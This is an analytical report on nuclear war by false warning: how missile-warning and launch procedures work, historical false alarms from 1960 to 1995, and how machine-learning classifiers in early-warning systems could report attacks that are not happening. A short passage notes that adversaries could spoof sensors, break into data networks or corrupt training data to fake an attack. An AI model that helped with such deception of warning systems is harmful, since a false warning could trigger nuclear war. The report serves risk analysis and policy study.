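# Nuclear war by false warning: how AI could contribute, and whether humanity would recover

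## How a missile warning reaches the person who can order a launch

Nuclear war by false warning starts when a government acts on evidence of an attack, or a comparable danger, that does not exist. The evidence may be a sensor alarm, an intelligence report or a forged recording. Governments have faced this risk since the first missile-warning radars went up around 1960. Interest has revived because militaries are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems that collect and sort such evidence. Whether an error leads to a launch depends heavily on how a state organises its warning system, and above all on how many minutes the leader has to decide after hearing the warning.

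Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Some 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles and the rest await dismantling. Russia holds about 4,400 of the stockpiled warheads, the United States 3,700, China 620, France 290, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. About 4,012 are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert, mounted on ballistic missiles that crews could fire within minutes of an order, and nearly all of these are American or Russian. The alert warheads matter most in a false warning because warheads in storage could not be launched within half an hour. The figures are estimates, and they are less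 certain than they used to be because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a state warns, orders and holds back its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the American version alone includes more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. NC3 has to meet two competing demands, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the "always/never rule". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in NC3 is for now mostly used for maintenance forecasting,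 training and routine monitoring, though official secrecy makes that hard to check.

### From the rocket plume to the silo

When a missile leaves a silo in Russia for the United States, its engines burn for a few minutes, and infrared sensors on American satellites detect their intense heat within a minute or two of launch. Hays thinks an indication from the present satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president. Once the engines cut out, the missile coasts and these sensors largely lose track of it. Operators then know where something hot rose from and which way it was heading, but not much about what it carries.

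Ground radars come next. A radar in Alaska, Greenland or Britain can detect the missile only after it has climbed above the horizon, so confirmation comes several minutes after the satellite report. Radar adds the missile's position and speed, which computers use to predict where the warheads will land.

American practice is to believe in an attack only when both infrared sensors and radars report it, a rule called dual phenomenology. The two rely on different physics, so whatever deceives an infrared sensor is unlikely to deceive a radar at the same moment. When Soviet satellites reported American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no radar track to confirm them and judged the alarm false. The rule depends on both kinds of sensor covering the direction of attack. Hays points out that the United States has closed its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia,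 which leaves it more exposed to missiles from the south. The rule also depends on people being able to tell which sensor reported what, which can be harder when software combines the data into a single verdict.

While the radars search, the command posts hold a series of scripted conferences over secure lines, which Hays describes. The first is for assessing the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, the president joins a missile attack conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. A final conference is for overseeing the sending of orders. Only the president can authorise a launch. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds strike options and communications gear, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".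 He then chooses from plans that officers prepared long before.

The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once. One route is an aircraft that trails a long antenna and transmits a very low frequency signal to submerged submarines. Missile crews compare the message with sealed codes, and two people must act together to fire. These checks are strict, but they confirm only that the order is genuine. Crews in the launch capsules have no way to check whether the attack is real, so all the protection against a false warning comes earlier, from the people who read the sensors and the people in the conference.

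No government publishes a timetable for this process. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of total warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for missiles from submarines. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who spent decades reconstructing the procedure, estimated that the first assessment takes about three minutes and that land-based missiles leave about five minutes after the president's order. The table combines rounded figures like these, and any of them could be off by a few minutes.

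| Step | Land-based missile, about 30 minutes' flight | Missile from a submarine near the coast, about 10 to 15 minutes' flight |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite detects the launch | Minute 1–2 | Minute 1–2 |
| Command centre gives a first assessment | Minute 3–5 | Minute 3–5 |
| Leader joins the conference | Minute 5–10 | Minute 5–8, if aides can reach him |
| Radar confirms | About minute 10, later on some routes | Within a few minutes, if a radar faces that way |
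| Latest useful order | About minute 20–25 | About minute 5–10 |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | About 5 minutes after the order | About 5 minutes after the order |

If the missile is launched from land, the president has roughly ten to fifteen minutes to decide, less any time spent on the briefing or on running to a helicopter. If it is launched from a submarine, there may be no time left. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could destroy the White House in six to eight minutes. Because the American silos are far inland, a submarine attack would reach the president in Washington somewhat sooner than it reached the missiles.

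### Why anyone would fire before impact

Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles after an incoming attack is reported but before it lands. Another common name is launch on warning. (Usage is not uniform: Hays keeps "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations and calls the earlier one "launch on tactical warning".)

Governments have reason to want the option of launching on warning because silos do not move. An enemy knows where they are, and a modern missile can carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can destroy the contents of up to ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure in a crisis to fire first or lose their best weapons. Russia and the United States have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. The option can also deter an attack, since an attacker who expects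 to hit empty silos gains little by striking, so it may be worth having even for a government that never means to use it. Hays finds that American plans include launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and riding out the whole attack, and that Washington is deliberately vague about which it prefers. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does say that the United States keeps the capability to launch under attack but does not rely on it.

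Critics argue that launching early gains the United States little, because its submarines could still retaliate if every silo were destroyed. Kristensen and Korda count about 1,370 US warheads deployed on ballistic missiles, roughly 970 on submarines and 400 in silos, so losing every silo would remove less than a third of them. Submarines in port would also be lost, but the remaining warheads could still destroy any country on earth. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, went further and argued for scrapping the land-based missiles.

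Their second complaint is that if the warning is wrong, commanders can recall bombers but cannot recall or disable an intercontinental missile in flight. A president who waits through a real attack can still retaliate afterwards, whereas one who launches on a false alarm has started a nuclear war. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a launch-on-warning decision may have to fit into "mere minutes".

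For the United States, the critics seem to have the stronger argument as long as the submarines stay hidden. Shanahan worries that AI-assisted tracking could one day find them, which would weaken the argument for waiting. That argument is already weaker for a country with fewer submarines at sea and more of its nuclear forces on land, which is roughly Russia's position.

### Russia and China

Russia's chain resembles the American one, with infrared satellites, a ring of large radars and a president who has the authority to launch. Kristensen and Korda say that both countries rely on dual phenomenology. Russia is more open about firing early. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons.

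Russia also has Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which drew on interviews with Soviet officers, describes a system that entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. In his account, the leaders switch it on in a crisis. Instruments then monitor for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system checks whether it can still reach the high command. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without the officers, which is why Perimeter is usually described as "semi-automatic". The head of Russia's missile forces said in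 2011 that it was still on duty. How much its design has changed since the 1980s is not public.

A false report of missiles in flight would not meet Perimeter's conditions, because the system requires evidence of explosions. It does add sensors that could fail, and such a failure could help start a war by mistake. One of Hoffman's sources, the retired colonel Valery Yarynich, believed that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the leader trusting the system when he may be under attack.

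China is moving towards the launch-on-warning posture that the United States and Russia already have. For decades it kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime and planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. Since 2022 the US Department of Defense has assessed that China is adopting an "early warning counterstrike" strategy, under which it would launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Kristensen and Korda report that, according to the department's latest details, China has at least three early-warning satellites and large radars that can probably corroborate their alerts. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. China has also loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. According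 to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon took this as a sign that China could carry out an early warning counterstrike. There is no public evidence that the missiles in the new silos carry nuclear warheads, and SIPRI estimates that China has perhaps 34 deployed warheads in total.

Analysts dispute whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree. Kristensen and Korda infer from the American description that China's system would work much like the Russian and American ones. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably has no two-sensor rule. They read Chinese military and technical writing and found a strong interest in reaction speed and in fusing sensor data, but little discussion of procedural safeguards. They also think automated retaliation is unlikely. Neither side has direct evidence. Owning satellites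 and radars does not show that commanders must wait for both, and a secret launch procedure might well not appear in engineering journals. Richter and Tom say that high confidence is not possible.

In November 2025, China repeated its long-standing promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise offers little protection against a false warning, because a government that launches in response to one believes its enemy has already fired.

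### Catastrophe, extinction and collapse

Writers on nuclear war often run together three outcomes that need different evidence.

A global catastrophe is worldwide harm that humanity survives and may eventually repair. Any threshold for how much harm counts is a convention. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about large risks, used the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. A war could do immense damage without reaching that threshold. A war that killed half of humanity would far exceed it and still leave about four billion people alive.

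Human extinction means that nobody is left. Deaths in the billions do not establish it, since the claim concerns the last few thousand people in the least affected places as much as the first billion in the cities. (The same tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction, on the view that so small a remnant might not last.)

Unrecoverable collapse is the permanent loss of industrial civilisation while some people survive. To support a claim that it would happen, one must show that industry, trade and large-scale government would break down everywhere, and that no later generation would ever rebuild them. The second point is much harder to defend than the first because it covers every century that follows. A collapse that ended after three hundred years would count as a global catastrophe instead.

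## False alarms since 1960 and what stopped them

Crews who watch for missiles deal with false indications every day, and nearly all of these lead to nothing more than a short conference between duty officers. After two alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) published an unusually detailed count in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The count covers eighteen months of conferences involving the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that assesses warnings of attack.

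| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference, which senior officers join | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, which the president joins | 0 | 0 |

The satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also pick up other heat sources on the ground and in the atmosphere, and officers have to evaluate anything that looks like a missile. Four alarms reached a threat assessment conference. One came from a rocket body falling out of orbit, one from a Soviet training launch with an unusual track, and two from NORAD's own computers.

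The falling rocket body led to a call at four in the morning to William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reporting a missile launched off Oregon. Odom later told Brzezinski that the call made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) first made the records public.

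### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported dozens of Soviet missiles approaching. It had detected the Moon rising over Norway. The radar's pulses were strong enough to reach the Moon and return, and the echoes took about two and a half seconds, much longer than the designers had planned for. The computer matched each late echo to a more recent pulse, so it calculated that the Moon was only a few thousand kilometres away.

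The report sent NORAD to its maximum alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. In Eric Schlosser's account, *Command and Control* (2013), the Canadian officer in charge, Roy Slemon, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York for the United Nations, so a surprise attack that might kill him made little sense. Officers also had reason to doubt the radar because it had only just entered service. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, confirms that they quickly understood the alarm was false, but does not identify which clue convinced them.

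### NORAD's computers, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which at the time controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive puts the number at 1,400 missiles. The attack was a simulation. NORAD was testing software on its warning computers, and the test data somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that account. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that the failure could not be replicated, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one.

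Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though Jimmy Carter was not on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter in a memo that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and had not raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Odom sent the memo on to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). It is probably the better evidence, because Brown wrote it within two weeks of the alarm and had the military's reports, though he also had a reason to sound reassuring.

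Brown explained how officers caught the error. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Within a minute officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. A threat assessment conference ruled the alarm false in under six minutes. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting to NORAD's own assessment.)

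Seven months later, the false data was much cruder. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. The display cleared, then showed land-launched missiles. The Pentagon's display began to show an attack twelve minutes after the first alarm, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

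Investigators blamed a 46-cent circuit in a machine that passed NORAD's data to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit turned some of the zeros into twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because their own screens received the data by another route. Engineers never fully confirmed the cause, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again.

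Strategic Air Command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as its rules then required at any sign of attack. The president's airborne command post taxied into position to take off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. At the Pentagon, the duty officer called a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew nothing was happening. Under standard procedure, the conference led the Pacific Command to prepare its own airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

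Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fitted no pattern expected of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Strategic Air Command's alert still lasted 33 minutes. Engineers then installed a software fix to catch a repeat. The fix failed on 6 June, when NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

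Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that during one of these alarms Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June looks right, because the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and 2,200 is the sort of number that the faulty circuit would produce. If so, the news reaching the White House lagged well behind what the duty officers already knew.

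### Petrov, 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time. Since 1981 the KGB's main task had been to detect any Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Less than four weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that American intelligence advisers concluded in 1990 that Washington might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" that year.

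Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre outside Moscow that received data from a new network of warning satellites. He later told David Hoffman that the system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Investigators eventually traced the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds near an American missile base, at an angle that triggered a satellite's sensor.

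Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and it led to no known alert of Soviet missiles. He had to decide before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites, which the military had rushed into service. Operators watching for a visible missile plume also could not find one. The radars later detected no missiles.

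### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a large rocket climbing from the direction of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled an American missile launched from a submarine. Russian planners had long feared that an attack might begin with a single warhead exploded high above the country to blind its radars. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

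This warning did reach Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who said he had activated his nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). It is the only publicly known case of a leader doing so in response to a warning. Within minutes, the operators had tracked the rocket long enough to see that it was heading away from Russia.

### What exposed the errors

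The most dependable protection was sensor data that the fault had not affected. In 1979 and 1980 the errors occurred between the sensors and the screens, and officers caught them quickly because they could check the sensor data separately. A second sensor would have helped less with the Norwegian rocket, because the rocket was real. A satellite and a radar could both have detected it correctly, and the people reading the data could still have mistaken it for a weapon.

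The size of an apparent attack is a weaker clue to whether it is real than Petrov's story suggests. He thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, but in 1995 a single rocket alarmed the Russians because it matched a plan of attack they expected. The 1979 simulation was designed to look like a real war, so its scale gave nobody a reason to doubt it. In each case officers compared the warning with their own idea of how a war would begin, which helps only if the enemy has the same idea.

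The political situation made an attack seem less likely in 1960 and 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that relations in 1979 were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start. In 1983 political tensions made an attack seem more likely, but Petrov still judged the warning false. His distrust of a new system is also hard to rely on, because such distrust fades once the system has worked for a few years, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, can take its place.

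Distrust of warnings also carries a risk. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead crews to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after officers recognised the June data as false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a genuine attack that began with stray data.

### Safeguards that cause failures

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding more checks can backfire. He was applying normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984 after studying disasters such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow held that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex in this sense if its parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see,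 and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they can still be rare.

A rival school held that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if leaders put safety first, install backups, train people hard and learn from mistakes. Sagan thought this theory should easily hold for American nuclear weapons, since the military had money and discipline and had never started an accidental war. In the archives he found many more near-accidents than the theory would lead one to expect, including some set off by safeguards.

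During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Air Force hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to close a gap in its coverage. On 28 October, the operators were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the combination for an attack and reported that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida. NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred.

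The Air Force kept a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs circling near Thule so that, if NORAD lost contact with the base's radar, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 a fire on board forced the crew to bail out, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. Conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had the plane hit the base, NORAD would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as it would have expected in an attack.

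The 1980 alarm fits the theory well. A message sent to confirm that the lines worked became a false report of an attack, and a conference called to calm the situation led to an aircraft taking off. Sagan argued more generally that backups are often less independent than they look, make a system harder to understand, and lead people to take more risks because they trust them.

He also doubted that organisations learn from false alarms, because one that blames a cheap chip or a careless technician can leave its design alone. The records offer some support for this. After the November 1979 alarm, Brown assured Carter that new testing rules had made a recurrence impossible. The following March, test data entered the warning system as real data twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). One case was caused by a computer error at a new radar, the other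 by an operator in Australia who set a switch wrongly. Officers recognised both errors immediately because generals were supervising the tests.

But the military did learn some things. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980. Afterwards it changed the format of the line-check message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending out. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensor data before alerting the bombers. The GAO, Congress's auditor, judged that these and other changes should prevent a repeat of either failure. Bruce Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. That suggests the military got better at handling errors, though Sagan would reply that the next dangerous failure will be one nobody has prepared for.

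### How close were the close calls?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed the alleged crises since 1945 and a dozen technical incidents, and ranked them from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He credits careful people and thinks luck had little to do with it. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers at Chatham House, the London institute, think instead that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying their orders.

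The sceptics are right that none of the American alarms led to a missile attack conference, and starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of sending it to war. They also have a good case on Petrov. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that one duty officer was decisive, since commanders above him would also have had to judge the warning and would have looked for radar confirmation. The Russian government said much the same in 2006. Blair was more worried, and thought that Soviet leaders with a few minutes to decide might have believed an officer who told them an attack had begun. No document shows what they would have done. Petrov's judgement clearly lowered the risk, but the evidence doesn't support the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

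Doubts about the 1995 alarm are also reasonable. Much of its dramatic reputation comes from a remark Yeltsin made to reporters the next day, during an unpopular war in Chechnya. There is no public evidence that Russian missile forces prepared to fire.

The sceptics are less convincing on what the same faults would have led to at a more dangerous time. Sagan argued that the 1979 and 1980 alarms might have gone further during Soviet missile tests or a crisis in relations. Each side could also see some of what the other was doing. After reading about the November alarm in the press, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, and then a chain reaction. A US defense official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

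Five alarms without a launch are too few to resolve the dispute, because that record would be unsurprising at very different levels of risk. If each alarm had carried a one-in-ten chance of ending in a launch, the chance of getting through all five would still have been about 59 per cent. If the risk per alarm had been ten times lower, at one in a hundred, that chance would have been about 95 per cent.

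Selection effects weaken the record further. Only alarms that did not end in war are available for study, so every one of them comes with an explanation of what stopped it, whether or not that safeguard was reliable. (This effect is not total, since a nuclear war in 1983 would probably have left some historians alive.)

Secrecy hides other cases. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980, a six-second forerunner of the June alarms, for about three decades. The political scientist Andrew Bennett concludes that the known close calls are a biased and incomplete sample that can at best set a lower bound on the risk. Journalists and memoir writers bias the record the other way by preferring the most frightening version of a story, as the confusion over Brzezinski's telephone call shows. Most of the detailed evidence is American. The Soviet record depends heavily on interviews, and China,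 India and Pakistan have published no comparable count of false alarms.

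## How AI in early-warning systems can report an attack that is not happening

In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors on NORAD's displays because they could look at the sensor data separately. Some of the software that now processes this data uses machine learning, which means it works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. It can remove many of the false indications that crews deal with every day, but it can also make its own mistakes. The most dangerous are those that make two sensors appear to agree.

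### What is in use and what is planned

There is little public evidence on AI in early-warning systems, and most of it is American. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 meeting of thirty officials, academics and other specialists, who broadly agreed that AI was already part of early warning and signal processing. This was mainly "classic" AI, programs with hand-written rules, which the United States uses to combine data from several command centres. The US government was probably exploring machine learning as well, but it was unclear whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

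The evidence of machine learning is more specific for one working system. In September 2025 a missile-warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE, new software for processing data from infrared satellites. An executive at SciTec (2025), which developed the software, said that it had AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and made the system much more sensitive. The Space Operations Command, which runs the squadron, credited the software with more speed and accuracy but did not mention AI. Contractors have a reason to advertise AI, so it is uncertain how much FORGE relies on it. Machine learning probably helps to clean up images and pick out faint signals, but nobody has said publicly that it decides whether a launch is an attack.

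The Space Force has described another program in more detail. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and get about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A real event is any missile launch, including a test. These figures imply only five or six launches a month, which seems low, so they may not count the same things. The program uses features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real one. The Space Force planned to start using it in early 2025 but does not appear to have announced that it did. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the uses of AI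 the Space Force has since listed include tools that help warning crews identify tracked threats.

More ambitious software is still being planned. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies that closed in September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for AI that would combine radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. The Pentagon wants the results within five seconds of receiving the data. Analysts could review the alerts, a person could merely supervise, or the alerts could feed automated processes. The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear decisions.

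General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be "central" to modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though people would keep the final say over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Their conclusion is speculative, because the laboratory agreements concern research and safety evaluation, and participants at the 2025 workshop heard that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI.

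The evidence from China consists of research papers. Richter and Tom describe several in which researchers linked to the military used AI to combine measurements from different sensors into a single judgement of whether an object is a ballistic missile. These papers show interest in the method, but they do not show that any Chinese warning centre uses it.

### From a heat signal to an alarm

Missile-warning software first links bright spots in successive satellite images into a track. A classifier, which is a program that sorts things into categories, then compares the track with those it learned from and scores how closely it resembles a missile's. If the score is above a threshold, the operator gets an alert.

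The threshold engineers set matters as much as the quality of the classifier. A lower threshold catches more real missiles but also produces more false alarms. An executive at Northrop Grumman, which was developing the false-track program, told C4ISRNET that better sensors make the problem worse because they also pick up more things that are not missiles.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If *p* is the chance that a track is real, an alarm is worth raising when *p* × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). The threshold should therefore be:

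cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a missile is a thousand times worse than wasting a minute of an operator's time, the program should flag anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. The threshold should be higher in missile defence, where a false alarm may waste an interceptor. Interceptors are expensive and scarce, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The threshold should be higher still for a warning that could lead a president to launch, because a false alarm could then do as much harm as a missed attack. A threshold set for alerts that an operator will check is dangerous if the same alerts go straight to a person or machine that treats them as confirmed.

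Governments may also weigh missed attacks and false alarms differently. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. A designer more worried about missed attacks would tend to choose a lower threshold for reporting an attack.

### Learning about an attack that has never happened

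A classifier can learn what a rising missile looks like because satellites have recorded many launches, but there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to train it on. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that there have also been too few nuclear crises to train a model on. Engineers can simulate attacks, but they have to guess how an enemy would start a war. Petrov expected a huge attack, while Russian planners in 1995 feared a single missile. A model trained on simulations would reflect whichever expectation its designers had.

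A model may also learn the quirks of the simulator. A model trained on similar simulations might well have classified the test data that reached NORAD's screens in 1979 as a real attack, because the data would have closely matched its training examples.

Classifiers are most reliable on data that resembles their training data, and warning data keeps changing. The Space Force has just retired the last of its 1970s-era warning satellites (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*), and the Pentagon is developing a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to track missiles (GAO, 2026). Recordings from the old satellites, which watched from much farther away, may be a poor guide to what the new ones detect. Foreign weapons change too, and engineers have to add each new type to the training data. A war would bring large fires, interceptors and many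 launches at once, so a model trained mostly on peacetime data could do worst during a crisis. In 1983, sunlight from an unusual angle caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system, and a classifier could make the same mistake if its training data did not include that angle.

Bad inputs can cause a false warning even when the model works as intended. A failing detector may report heat that is not there, or someone may again load test data by mistake. An enemy could also try to deceive the system by sending the sensors misleading signals, breaking into the networks that carry the data, or corrupting the training examples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that such tampering could spread unnoticed because large models are hard to inspect. Few governments would want to fake an attack by their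 own forces, since the victim might retaliate. But a third party might want to start a war between two others, and a state planning a real attack might want to confuse its enemy's warning system first.

AI could also remove clues that have helped people recognise false warnings. In June 1980, the number of missiles on the screens changed at random, which helped officers recognise a fault. A model designed to turn messy data into one clear verdict might have discarded the odd values or matched the data to the nearest familiar pattern, making the display more convincing. The officers would probably have struggled to find out how the model had reached its verdict.

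The display might also have included a confidence score. People naturally read a score of 99 per cent as a 99 per cent chance that the alarm is real, but this is correct only if about 99 of every 100 alarms with that score are real. Engineers can check this for ordinary launches, which happen often, but not for nuclear attacks. The Soviet computer in 1983 also rated its false warning as highly reliable.

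### Why two sensors can be little better than one

Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare enough, even when the warning system is very good. The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic, not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose a country suffers a real attack once in a thousand years on average, and its satellites detect every real attack but also produce two false alarms a year. A thousand years would then bring one real alarm and 2,000 false ones, so an alarm has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real.

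Dual phenomenology makes alarms more reliable by checking them with a second, independent type of sensor. If a radar confirmed every real attack but only one false alarm in 1,000, then over the same thousand years it would confirm the one real attack and two of the false alarms. A confirmed alarm would therefore be real about one time in three.

If a single model interprets both sensors, whatever causes it to misread the satellite data may also cause it to misread the radar data. If one false alarm in ten appeared on both as a result, the chance that a double alarm is real would fall to about 1 in 200.

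An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the last column of the table uses an assumed attack rate 100 times higher, with everything else the same.

| Alarm comes from | Chance it is real at 0.001 attacks a year | Chance it is real at 0.1 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | About 1 in 2,000 | About 5% |
| Two independent sensors | About 1 in 3 | About 98% |
| Two sensors read by a shared model | About 1 in 200 | About 33% |

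A president who thought the sensors were independent would put the chance of a false alarm in the crisis at 2 per cent. If the sensors actually shared a model, the chance would be 67 per cent.

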